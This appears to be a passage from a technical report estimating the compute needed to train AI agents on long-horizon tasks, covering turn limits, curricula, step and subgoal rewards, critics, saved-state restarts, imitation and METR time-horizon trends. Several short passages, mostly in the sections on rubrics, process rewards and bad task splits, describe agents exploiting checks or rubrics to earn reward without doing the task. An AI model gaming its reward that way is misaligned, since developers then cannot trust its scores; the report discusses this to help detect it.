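In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) investigated when to stop raising the turn limit. They trained separate models with fixed limits of 10 to 80 turns on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the best-of-eight score rose from about 17% with a 10-turn limit to about 60% with a 30-turn limit, and limits up to 60 turns brought no further gain. On BFCL, a set of function-calling tasks, scores were level for limits from 20 to 50 turns.

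Their method sets the limit automatically from the 100 most recent successful rollouts. Its target is the length that 90% of them stay within, plus ten turns. After each update, it moves the current limit a tenth of the way towards the target, so the limit can fall as well as rise. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with this method succeeded in 78% of attempts on AppWorld, compared with 68% for the staged schedule from *AgentGym-RL* and 66% for a fixed limit of 50 turns. For the smaller model, the method beat the best staged schedule by only about two points. Zhang and colleagues report that it used 28% fewer tokens to bring the smaller model to a 50% success rate.

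A saving of 28% barely matters when the number of rollouts is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The plateau shows only that few AppWorld tasks need more than 30 turns. The method could go wrong on a mixture of short and long tasks. If the long tasks nearly always fail, most successful rollouts come from short tasks, and the limit shrinks to fit those. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single limit may leave hard tasks with too few turns.

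### What a curriculum can save

Suppose rollout length doubles at every stage, and each stage takes the same number of rollouts. If the last stage costs $1 million, the earlier ones cost $500,000, $250,000, $125,000 and so on, which add up to just under another million. The full-length stage is half the bill, however many stages there are. (Where attention dominates the compute, cost quadruples when length doubles, and the last stage is three-quarters of the bill.)

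Not counting attention, a curriculum like this uses twice as much compute as its last stage alone. It saves compute only if the model then needs far fewer full-length rollouts than it would have without the earlier stages. In the running example, the developer might use seven stages, with rollouts growing from 15,625 tokens to a million, and begin with 3.2 million rollouts in the shortest stage.

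| Rollouts each time length doubles | Full-length rollouts | Total compute | Last stage's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | 3.2 million | 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 50% |
| Fall by a quarter | 570,000 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% |
| Halve | 50,000 | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 14% |
| Fall by three-quarters | 780 | 7.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 1% |

Training a model that starts at full length and stays at a 0.004% success rate takes 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the most compute-intensive curriculum in the table uses about 1/45 of that because it avoids failed rollouts, and this saving is probably the most dependable benefit of a curriculum. The same curriculum uses twice the basic estimate of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which assumes that enough rollouts succeed from the start.

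The exponent b describes how the number of rollouts changes with length, and halving the number at each stage corresponds to b = −1. The main experiment in *H1* used as many updates for chains of five as for single questions, although the small gain from the last stage suggests that fewer would have been enough. In the test with scarce long data, one curriculum got almost the same accuracy on chains of four with 70 updates at that length instead of 150. But it needed twice as many updates on chains of two and three, so most of the training moved to shorter problems. Shorter problems take less compute, but this shift can't save much when lengths differ by only a factor of two.

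### Reasoning for longer than in training

A model trained only on 16,000-token rollouts usually can't make good use of 500,000 tokens. It either stops early, because training rewarded only answers that fit within the limit, or carries on and becomes repetitive. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing a long attempt into turns no longer than a training rollout.

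The model works on a maths problem for up to 16,000 tokens. It then summarizes what it tried and concluded in one or two paragraphs, and discards the reasoning. On the next turn it sees only the problem and the summary. It may check the earlier answer, refine it or try another approach before writing a new summary. Twelve turns allow 192,000 tokens of reasoning, but the model never has more than about 20,000 tokens in its context, apart from the problem.

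Training teaches the model to reason from summaries. For each problem, the model works through three turns, the program picks two of the resulting summaries, and the model makes eight attempts from each. Group-relative training then reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. The program also stores the summaries so that, on later passes through the problems, the model can start from a stored one and practise the sixth turn, for example, without generating the first three again.

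Wu and colleagues compare the training compute for one update, per problem, using these formulas:

Full-length rollouts: G × T² × L²

Reasoning Cache: (R + G × S) × L²

L is the length of one turn, T is the number of turns in a full-length rollout, and G is the number of rollouts in a group. R is the number of turns the model runs to produce summaries, and S is the number of summaries it starts from. With the paper's settings (G = 8, R = 3, S = 2), Reasoning Cache takes 19 × L² compute, however long the rollouts will be in deployment. Training on full-length rollouts of 12 turns (T = 12) takes 1,152 × L², about 61 times as much.

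These formulas have squared terms because they assume that attention dominates compute. If compute per token is constant instead, the saving is only about fivefold. For the running example's 100-billion-parameter model with full attention, the saving is about twelvefold. All these figures assume the same number of updates for both methods. But the saving grows with T with any type of attention, because Reasoning Cache's training compute doesn't depend on T.

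With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 66% of the problems from a November 2025 maths competition using 192,000 tokens each, and nearly 70% using 512,000. The untrained model solved 40% with 16,000 tokens. On problems that the untrained model had failed 256 times in a row, the trained model solved nearly 35% within sixteen attempts of 256,000 tokens, so the extra length does more than replace repeated attempts.

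Much of the improvement came from summarising and starting again. The untrained model reached 57% on the competition by following this procedure, and a model with ordinary reinforcement learning on 32,000-token rollouts reached 60%. On science problems, the special training added almost nothing to ordinary reinforcement learning once both models used the procedure (34.1% compared with 33.5%).

The training works because every turn ends with an answer that a program can check, but an agent two hours into an eight-hour software job has no finished product to score. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward gives the model no reason to use a turn to gather information that helps only later. They expect the method to do badly on problems that require a long search, where a short summary can't record everything the model has ruled out.

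### Compute extrapolation

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls this behaviour compute extrapolation. The definition uses an amount of compute per task, N, chosen so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use N or less. A model shows compute extrapolation if its performance keeps rising when it uses more than N on a single task. The 99% threshold prevents one unusually long training task from changing the result.

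He describes the effect with a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted from the trend below N. If the trend predicts a gain of ten percentage points for a given increase in compute and the model gains five, the slope is 0.5.

Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had almost none of this ability, and that developers began to master it only in the year before his November 2026 article, perhaps only in some domains. He expects it to come more easily in mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise small steps forward. He thinks the ceiling may often be a thousand to a million times N, or that there may be none. This is a guess, and outsiders can rarely test it because they don't know how much compute developers use per task in training.

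Reasoning Cache offers a rough, small-scale check. Its model trained on 16,000-token rollouts and still improved at 512,000 tokens, which suggests a ceiling of at least 32 times the training length. The true multiple is lower because some training rollouts started from stored summaries of several earlier turns. The gains were also shrinking, and going from 192,000 to 512,000 tokens added less than four percentage points.

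If frontier models do extrapolate, a long time horizon is weak evidence of how long their training rollouts were. A model that completes half of METR's 12-hour tasks may have trained on very few tasks of that length. But compute per task isn't the same as task horizon. A model can use a million tokens on a maths problem that takes two lines to state, and learning to do that may not prepare it for a project whose circumstances change while it works.

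### Do small gains in accuracy add up?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) gives another reason to expect a lot from short training, because small gains in accuracy at each step can compound and let a model complete much longer tasks. If any mistake ruins the task, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate and so doubles the number of steps at which a model succeeds half the time, but the gain would barely show up in a test of single steps.

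Training only on short tasks doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to keep extending the horizon. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right makes about one mistake per thousand steps, so the developer has to run about a thousand steps to see one, whether in a single long rollout or many short ones. Each doubling of the horizon therefore doubles the compute per mistake. The developer can avoid this by choosing short tasks that are hard enough for the model to fail often, provided that what it learns from them also makes it more reliable on easy steps.

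Motwani and colleagues dispute that accuracy on single steps compounds in this way. Before training, their model answered 82.8% of single questions correctly. If mistakes were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two questions, but it solved 35.1%. Using the whole compute budget to train on single questions raised accuracy on them by four points, but raised accuracy on chains of five by only 0.3 points. They conclude that long chains require skills of their own, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

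Part of the gap could simply come from the awkward numbers that can result when one answer is inserted into the next question, which may make a question harder in a chain than it was alone. Still, the curriculum didn't close the gap. Given its 86% accuracy on single questions, the trained model would be expected to solve 47% of chains of five, but it solved fewer than 10%.

### Planning skills that work at any length

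AI Futures Project puts less weight on accuracy at each step and more on general skills such as planning. Its example is Mark Zuckerberg's twenty years at Facebook. He programmed the site, raised money and hired people one stage at a time, with perhaps a vague idea of where it was going, and changed his plans when things went wrong. An agent might learn the same habits on tasks of a few hours and then use them on much longer ones. AI Futures Project therefore thinks time horizons may grow faster than exponentially.

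AI Futures Project attributes those habits to people's extensive practice at long tasks, such as writing term papers, finishing video games and maintaining friendships, and to hundreds of millions of years of evolution in which animals sought mates and avoided predators. The human case therefore shows at most that someone who has managed projects of a few months can manage one that lasts years. It is no evidence that short training alone produces long-term planning. Language models may pick up some of the same habits from text about long projects, but the blog post also points out that Claude went in circles for hours when playing a Pokémon game, despite having been trained on such text.

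### Mistakes that appear only late

The chains in *H1* are long only in a limited sense. The model sees every question at the start, each has one right answer, and a mistake changes only the numbers that follow. Real projects also contain decisions that look right at first and cause trouble much later. Suppose an agent chooses a database layout on the first day of a project. It works well with a small set of test data, but on the fourth day, with the real data, every search takes several minutes. Training on one-day tasks rewards this layout. More one-day rollouts won't correct the error and may reinforce it, because each ends before the searches slow down.

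Other late mistakes come from the length of the rollout itself. After several days, an agent's notes may contradict each other, or it may have lost track of an instruction from the first hour. If these problems only start after 500 turns, 100-turn rollouts will never contain an example. Frequent summaries keep the context short, but each one can omit an essential detail. If the chance of that is 1% per summary, the agent gets through 12 summaries without such an omission 89% of the time, and through 300 only 5% of the time.

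Developers can include some of these situations in short training by starting rollouts partway through a task. They could save the state of a badly organised project on its fourth day and have the agent take over from there, much as Reasoning Cache starts from stored summaries. This would teach the agent to repair a bad layout but not to choose a good one on the first day, since the agent that made the choice never receives the reward.

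Some training at full length therefore seems hard to avoid for work with delayed consequences, but a small amount may be enough. Suppose a model is already competent at shorter tasks, and late mistakes ruin 30% of its rollouts of 10 million tokens. A thousand rollouts would then include about 300 of these failures. Generating and training on those thousand rollouts would take the model in the running example 8 × 10^21 FLOP, leaving out attention, or about 0.3% of the original estimate of 2.6 × 10^24. If the model needed 100,000 rollouts, roughly as many as Morris and colleagues used to set 13 numbers, the total would be 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 31% of the estimate. About 320,000 rollouts would use as much compute as the original estimate. Full-length training therefore needs little compute only if there are few kinds of late mistakes and they occur often enough for the model to learn from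 a small sample.

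## Correcting for feedback on parts of a task

A developer who needs long rollouts may still be able to score each one before it ends. Suppose a program checks the agent's work at ten points during a rollout. The rollout uses the same number of tokens, but the developer gets ten scores, each for the actions in one part. This can greatly reduce the number of rollouts a model needs, if someone can define the parts and passing all of them means the agent has completed the task.

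### Ten scores from a million tokens

Suppose the 500-step, million-token rollout in the running example is split into ten parts of 50 steps, and the model has a 60% chance of passing each part. It then passes all ten about 0.6% of the time. With a single score at the end, 68% of groups of 64 rollouts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. With a score for each part, about 38 of the 64 rollouts pass the first part and 26 fail it, so the model can learn from the difference. The credit horizon also drops from at most 499 later steps to at most 49.

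Let p be the chance of passing one part and P the chance of passing all of them. If training raises p for a single part by a small amount δ, P rises by only δ × P/p, because the other nine parts have to go right as well. The variance of a pass-or-fail score is p(1 − p) for the part and P(1 − P) for the whole task. The number of rollouts needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect, so scoring the parts reduces it by a factor of

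[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [P / (1 − P)]

which is the odds of passing a part divided by the odds of passing everything.

| Chance of passing each part | Chance of passing all ten | Groups of 64 with no complete success | Reduction in rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% | 99.96% | 73,000-fold |
| 60% | 0.6% | 68% | 250-fold |
| 80% | 11% | 0.07% | 33-fold |
| 93% | 48% | Practically none | 14-fold |
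| 99% | 90% | Practically none | 10-fold |

A weak model benefits most because it would otherwise rarely succeed. For a reliable model, the number of rollouts falls by a factor that approaches the number of parts. If a developer keeps the parts at a fixed length as tasks get longer, the number of parts grows with the task, and the exponent b for the number of rollouts falls by about 1. Compute then grows in proportion to task length in cases where noisy credit would have made it grow with the square. The exponent a doesn't change, since the agent still has to work through every part.

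These figures assume that every rollout includes a fair attempt at each part. If failing one part ruins the rest, only 1% of rollouts in the 60% case reach the tenth part without an earlier failure. The average rollout then provides about 2.5 useful scores instead of ten, and the model gets almost no training on the late parts until it masters the early ones.

### Subgoals and macro actions

A developer can split a task into subgoals, each with its own check, or shorten it with macro actions, which let the agent carry out several actions in one turn. Kim, Cho and colleagues, at Microsoft Research Asia and Yonsei University, tested both in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026). They built tasks that follow the same rules and require the same kind of reasoning, but take different numbers of actions to complete. In Sudoku, for example, they varied the number of empty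 cells in a 9 × 9 grid. They also used Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. According to labindex's *horizon length*, an index entry on the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers checked their findings on a 4-billion-parameter model and on two commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, which they could presumably test but not retrain.

Longer tasks alone made training unstable, which Kim and colleagues attribute to harder exploration and poorer credit assignment. On long puzzles, success rates sometimes rose and then collapsed. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an automated summary of the study, places the collapse at the third and fourth levels of length, Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells.

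The researchers then let the model fill several cells per turn. Training became stable and success rates rose sharply. Letting the model choose how many cells to fill worked better than fixing the number, which could make it overshoot. They also tried subgoals, such as completing one 3 × 3 block of the grid. The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that these two strategies improved results on Sudoku, Rush Hour and web navigation. According to labindex, the model eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again during training.

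Models trained with shortened horizons also did better on puzzles longer than any they had practised on. According to WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45, but it struggled when a puzzle required a technique it hadn't met in training. Much of the success on longer puzzles is what one would expect from how per-cell accuracy compounds. A model that gets 98.5% of cells right solves a 25-cell puzzle 69% of the time and, with no further skill, a 45-cell puzzle 51% of the time.

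The study supports part of the compute argument, because length made training harder when nothing else changed. But the remedy was to redesign the actions and rewards, which takes labour and very little compute. The study also can't be used to estimate b, because a run that collapses doesn't show how much compute would have been enough.

Sudoku may be unusually favourable to this kind of transfer because the whole state of the task is visible on the board. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports much weaker transfer for the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. After learning to complete all the four-step workflows by imitating correct actions, the model completed 25% of eight-step workflows and none with sixteen steps. Even when given a correct history, it chose the right action after the fourth step only 69% of the time in eight-step workflows and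 50% in sixteen-step ones. The longer workflows also had more and larger files to keep track of, so length wasn't the only difference.

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* links successful transfer to a property it calls invariance to planning. An agent has this property if it takes the same actions toward a distant goal as it would if the next waypoint were the goal. A Sudoku solver can work this way because a correct digit stays correct whatever comes later, but an agent choosing a database layout, as in the earlier example, can't always.

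Macro actions have drawbacks. An agent that writes a script of twenty commands can't react when the third one fails. Bundling also raises success only if the model makes fewer mistakes in a bundle than it would taking one action at a time. A shorter horizon can also leave the agent too few actions to explore. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents limited to 20 actions learned slowly at first because of noisy credit, but on a complex content-management site they ended up better than agents with shorter limits. On a copy of Reddit, the limit made little difference.

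Subgoals can also give credit for work that a final score ignores. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) examined GRPO training on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Between 39% and 47% of rollouts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and GRPO gave them the same zero reward as rollouts that achieved nothing. Fewer than 27% succeeded completely. The paper's method, BEACON, splits each rollout at its milestones and credits progress within each segment, so that a late failure doesn't count against good early actions. In the paper's experiments, BEACON consistently beat GRPO on ALFWorld and two other benchmarks.

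Household tasks have obvious milestones, such as picking up the right object. When milestones are less obvious, the agent could set its own. *HiMAC* (2026), for example, trains a planner and an executor that improve together. This saves the labour of defining milestones by hand, but without an independent check on the agent's milestones, developers can detect a bad plan only from the final score.

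### Scoring every step

A process reward model is a second model that scores each of the agent's steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a version that estimates the probability q that a step is correct, given everything before it, and gives the agent a reward of log q. The reward is −0.01 when q is 99% and −4.6 when q is 1%. No step can earn more than zero, so training an agent on the sum of these rewards favors taking fewer steps, even when the agent should take more.

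The reward model has to learn from labelled steps. *TRCA* (2026) notes that the labels come from people or, often, from repeated rollouts. To label a step with repeated rollouts, the developer can run several continuations from it and record the share that succeed. With eight continuations from each of the 500 steps in a million-token rollout, labelling takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, as much as 500 ordinary rollouts. Labelling only the nine boundaries between ten parts of the rollout takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, as much as nine ordinary rollouts.

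Labelling the boundaries of a thousand rollouts would add only 0.3% to the running example's 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The overhead stays this small if the resulting reward model remains accurate on the other 3.2 million rollouts. But labelling works worst early in tasks that the agent almost never completes, where the developer most needs it, because all eight continuations usually fail whether the step was good or bad. If the reward model is as large as the agent and reads every rollout once, it also adds a quarter to the compute for each rollout.

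Some methods don't need separate labels. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the language model look back at a rollout and refine its estimate of each step's value. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) points out that existing step-level methods mainly redistribute an external reward. They may reduce noise, but they give the developer no new evidence about whether the work was good. Hindsight methods may also depend on successful rollouts, which *TRCA* notes are scarce early in training.

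Authors disagree about whether agents can exploit step scores more easily than final ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists step scores as harder to exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the reward model favours steps that merely look plausible, the agent may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also relies on a theorem about potential-based shaping, a way of adding step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Each step earns the change in Φ, a measure of progress such as the number of tests that pass. An agent that breaks a test and then repairs it gains nothing, because the two changes cancel. If Φ is set to zero at the end, the step rewards in a rollout add up to the same total whatever the agent does, ignoring discounting, so they can't outweigh the final score. But the theorem doesn't apply to a reward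 of log q, which isn't a change in Φ.

### Rubrics and critics

A rubric gives partial credit for features of the agent's output, such as code that runs, correct data handling and results that match a target. Someone has to write the rubric, and usually another model has to apply it. Partial credit is most useful when a rollout ends before the task is done, because unfinished work can still earn a score. It also gives the agent more ways to earn points without doing the task.

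*LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents for long web searches, uses a more cautious form of partial credit. It gives a capped bonus for calling search tools, and only when the final answer earns some credit, so an agent can't increase its reward by searching aimlessly and then giving up. However, failed rollouts still earn nothing, so the bonus helps little on tasks that the model almost never completes.

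A critic can give feedback at every point without a rubric, since the algorithm can credit an action with any rise in the critic's predicted chance of success. Training a critic as large as the agent adds at least 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, which raises the compute for a rollout by at least three-quarters. The critic therefore saves compute only if it reduces the number of rollouts by more than 40%.

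A developer can train a critic to predict the final outcome, or to match the prediction it makes a few steps later. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, both approaches become less effective as the gap between a decision and its consequences grows. *HiMAC* describes critics for language agents as notoriously inefficient and prone to diverge when rewards are sparse. Critics therefore tend to work worst on long tasks with sparse rewards, where developers would benefit most from them.

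### Restarting from a saved state

If a developer can save the sandbox's state partway through a task, the agent can practise late parts without first completing the early ones. One successful rollout with ten parts provides nine saved starting points. A model that passes each part 60% of the time needs about 165 full rollouts, or 165 million tokens, to complete the task once from scratch. If it starts each part from a good saved state, it needs about 17 short attempts, or 1.7 million new tokens, to pass every part once.

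This would solve much of the problem of rare success in the running example. The model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each of 1,000 steps, so it completes the whole task only 0.004% of the time. If the task is split into ten parts of 100 steps, the model passes each part 37% of the time, and almost every group of 64 attempts at a part would include both passes and failures. Total compute would return to about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, down from the 2.3 × 10^26 calculated earlier.

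The compute saved depends partly on how the software handles the history. An agent that starts at the tenth part may have to read 900,000 tokens of earlier work before it writes 100,000 of its own. Reading that history adds little compute if the system processes it once for the whole group of attempts or replaces it with a summary, but most of the saving disappears if the system processes the full history again for every attempt.

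Restarts also need an environment that developers can copy, and someone must first reach a good intermediate state. If the saved states come from a stronger agent, the weaker agent practises continuing tidy work and may still fail when it has to continue its own. Starting from the weaker agent's own saved states avoids this, but leaves few useful starting points if most of those states are already beyond repair.

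Returning to a task can help even without a saved state. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) gave agents up to four attempts at a puzzle, carrying experience over between attempts. Success on Minesweeper rose from 63.5% with one attempt to 97.8% with four. This suggests that the agent wasn't simply repeating its failures, since two other methods gained only 11 and 16 percentage points. It doesn't prove that the agent learned from them, because four independent attempts, each with a 63.5% chance of success, would also give about 98%.

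### Learning from recorded attempts

Training on recordings gives the model a signal for every token, with no need to identify the parts of a task or wait for a reward. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used recordings to train a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning research. The agent reads a paper, writes code and runs experiments, which can take around 12 hours. The main test was PaperBench, in which a judge model scores the agent's code against a rubric for successful reproduction that each original paper's authors helped define.

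To collect training data, Liu and colleagues built a pipeline that finds papers from leading conferences and writes rubrics for them by analysing the papers and their official code. A stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then attempted the tasks. The team filtered the attempts by quality and kept thousands of long recordings of them.

Most of these recordings were too long for the model's context window, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces. Each piece begins with the task instructions and the part in which the agent reads the paper, followed by a stretch of later work. The model learns to predict the agent's actions in that stretch. It can therefore be trained on the whole recording, though never all at once. Unlike a subgoal, a piece doesn't need a natural boundary or a check at the end.

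The researchers then used reinforcement learning, stopping rollouts after 2 hours at first, then 4, and finally 6. A judge model could still score the unfinished code against the rubric.

| Stage | Average PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training on the long recordings | 38.6 |
| After training on them | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| With a 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
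| With a 6-hour limit | 62.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which made the recordings | 69.8 |

Imitation accounts for 17 of the 24 points gained. It also increased the average number of turns from 115 to 733 and the average running time from 1.5 hours to 8.9, so part of what the model learned may simply have been to keep working. The later gains are harder to interpret because each longer limit also came with more training, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from longer rollouts and how much from more of them.

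Reinforcement learning on research tasks improved performance on other tasks only slightly. The final model solved 314 of 500 software repair tasks, compared with 304 for the model trained only by imitation. It also solved 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. It did better in some machine-learning competitions and worse in others. The differences on software and terminal tasks could easily be due to chance.

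Imitation needs very little compute compared with the running example. If the recordings consist of 5,000 attempts of a million tokens each, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on them once takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.1% of the example's total. This is low because Anthropic had already trained the model that produced the recordings, and KLong's total excludes the compute used to develop the skill in the first place. KLong was also still weaker than its teacher. Imitation therefore shows that a second developer can acquire long-task skills with little compute, but it is weaker evidence about the compute the first developer needs, or about tasks that no existing agent can complete.

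Training on longer recordings isn't always better. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared models trained on recordings with different maximum lengths. The model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens stopped too early, while the one trained with a limit of 16,000 often continued for too long. On one text-editing task, a model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 turns on average, while the 16,000-token model succeeded in three and took 23. In some of its failures on another task, the 16,000-token model wrote a working script, then broke it trying to fix a minor formatting problem. The tests are small, but they fit a broader difficulty with imitation, which is that recordings include many actions that didn't matter along with those that did.

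Distant goals can add to that difficulty. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), agents that learned to imitate actions towards more distant goals became worse at reaching nearby ones. The paper suggests this is because a distant goal provides little information about which action to take now. Adding subgoals to recordings might help, but somebody would have to identify them.

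### What resists splitting

Some work has no reliable intermediate score. A mathematician can't always tell whether a lemma is useful until the proof is complete, and an agent that earns points for every correct lemma may prove many irrelevant ones. In other work, a few actions determine the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 98-action run whose result depended on two actions: renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. The agent could have received high marks if the run had been graded with ten equally weighted scores.

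Parts that pass their own tests can also fail when combined. For example, one module may report a distance in metres while another expects feet. If ten parts each pass 95% of the time, all ten pass about 60% of the time. If each of the 45 pairs also has a 1% chance of being incompatible, the complete system works only 38% of the time. With 30 parts there are 435 pairs, and the chance that all of them are compatible is just over 1%. Most real projects have far fewer connections than this, but splitting a job into more parts creates more connections that the part scores don't measure.

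Managing the whole task is a skill in itself. *R-Horizon* tested reasoning models on chains of interdependent problems and found that even the most advanced ones did much worse than on separate problems, partly because they divided their thinking poorly among the problems. In the theoretical model of Motwani and colleagues, training only on single steps limits success on longer tasks, even when the model gets every step right in isolation. If each of the nine later steps requires an additional skill that the model applies correctly 90% of the time, it can complete at most 39% of ten-step tasks.

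Writing the checks also adds labour costs. The running example has 10,000 tasks, so splitting each into ten parts requires 100,000 checks. If a programmer takes half an hour to write and test each one, at $100 an hour, the checks cost $5 million, more than the $3.6 million of hardware time in the example. Automatic rubrics such as KLong's could reduce this cost, and a check is worth more when the developer can use it for several models. But cheap checks are likely to contain more errors, and an agent that makes millions of attempts has many chances to find them.

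### How a bad split shows in training

The clearest warning sign is that scores on the parts rise while success on the complete task stays flat. The agent may be exploiting the checks, or the parts may leave out something important. Developers can also multiply the pass rates of the parts and compare the result with success on the whole task. In the example with ten parts, this predicts 60% success but the developer would observe 38%, which suggests looking at how the parts fit together. A part that every rollout passes, or every rollout fails, is another sign that the task was split badly.

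The learning algorithm may also reward an action in one rollout and punish it in another, even though the situation is identical. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* measures how often this happens. Some of these contradictions are unavoidable when outcomes depend on chance, but if adding subgoals doesn't reduce them, the subgoals probably aren't separating good actions from bad ones.

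Repetitive behaviour is harder to interpret. An agent might repeat itself to collect a badly designed bonus, but *From Reasoning to Agentic* also cites agents that settled into safe, repetitive actions when they received only a final score. Adding more signals doesn't guarantee stability either. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) combined a final reward with token-by-token guidance while training a small model on school maths. This combination collapsed after 221 updates and GRPO alone after 412, but another way of combining the signals lasted all 500. After the collapse, the measured conflict between the two signals fell to zero because the final reward no longer produced any update, so a developer watching only that measure might have thought the problem was solved.

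Using one judge for both training and testing can hide these problems. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists bias shared by training and evaluation signals as a risk. Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues trained with a different judge from the one in the official benchmark. The two judges, each with its own rubrics, ranked three models in the same order, but the training judge scored the strongest model 8 points higher than the benchmark judge did, and the weakest 1 point higher. Three models are too few to show that the judges would still agree after an agent had trained against one of them.

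A developer can check for most of these failures by occasionally running the agent on complete tasks and scoring only the final result. Running 200 rollouts of a million tokens each takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on the 100-billion-parameter model, less than 0.002% of the running example's total. That is enough to estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. Testing at full length is therefore feasible even when training at full length would take too much compute, as long as the environment can be copied and the outcome arrives in time to be useful.

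## Checking the estimate against the record of frontier training

If training compute has to rise in proportion to task horizon, the fast growth in METR's time horizons should have come with equally fast growth in reinforcement learning compute. This may have happened. Reinforcement learning started as such a small share of training compute that developers could multiply it many times without changing the total much, and they often keep the exact figures confidential.

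### Horizons since the end of 2024

Lee lists METR's estimates for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 and for Claude Opus 4.6, and a METR note gives one for Claude Opus 4.5 from an older version of the test suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That figure is second-hand and has no interval.

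| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Roughly a factor of 2 either way |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Roughly a factor of 2 either way |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours | None given |

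The intervals for the two oldest models come from METR's rule of thumb for its past results. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every 3.4 months. The low and high ends of Opus 4.6's interval would give doubling times of 4.8 and 2.1 months. From o1 to Astra, the time horizon grew about 60-fold in 21 months, and Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

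The long tasks behind these numbers are the weakest part of the measurement. When METR (2026) released a new version of its test suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. One of METR's researchers has pointed out that if those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

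### How much compute the growth could have used

Training compute has grown more slowly than time horizons. In the Astral Codex Ten figures used earlier, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and algorithms account for threefold, which leaves about 3.6-fold a year for physical compute. A commenter replying to Ord gave almost the same rate, 12-fold every two years from 2022 to 2026. At 3.5-fold a year, the compute in the largest training runs would have grown about ninefold between o1 and Astra.

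Compute for reinforcement learning has grown much faster than total training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites an increase of more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the compute used to train the first reasoning models. He reads a chart that xAI showed in July 2025 as suggesting that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

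Suppose o1's reinforcement learning took 1% as much compute as its pretraining, and training on longer tasks produced the whole 60-fold gain in time horizon. The compute Astra's reinforcement learning would need then depends on a + b, the sum of the two exponents from earlier, which determines how steeply required compute rises with task horizon.

| How compute grows with task horizon | Increase in RL compute | Astra's RL compute, relative to o1's pretraining |
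|---|---|---|
| Not at all (a + b = 0) | None | 0.01 |
| In proportion (a + b = 1) | 60-fold | 0.6 |
| With the square (a + b = 2) | 3,600-fold | 36 |
| With the square, less threefold algorithmic progress a year | 530-fold | 5.3 |

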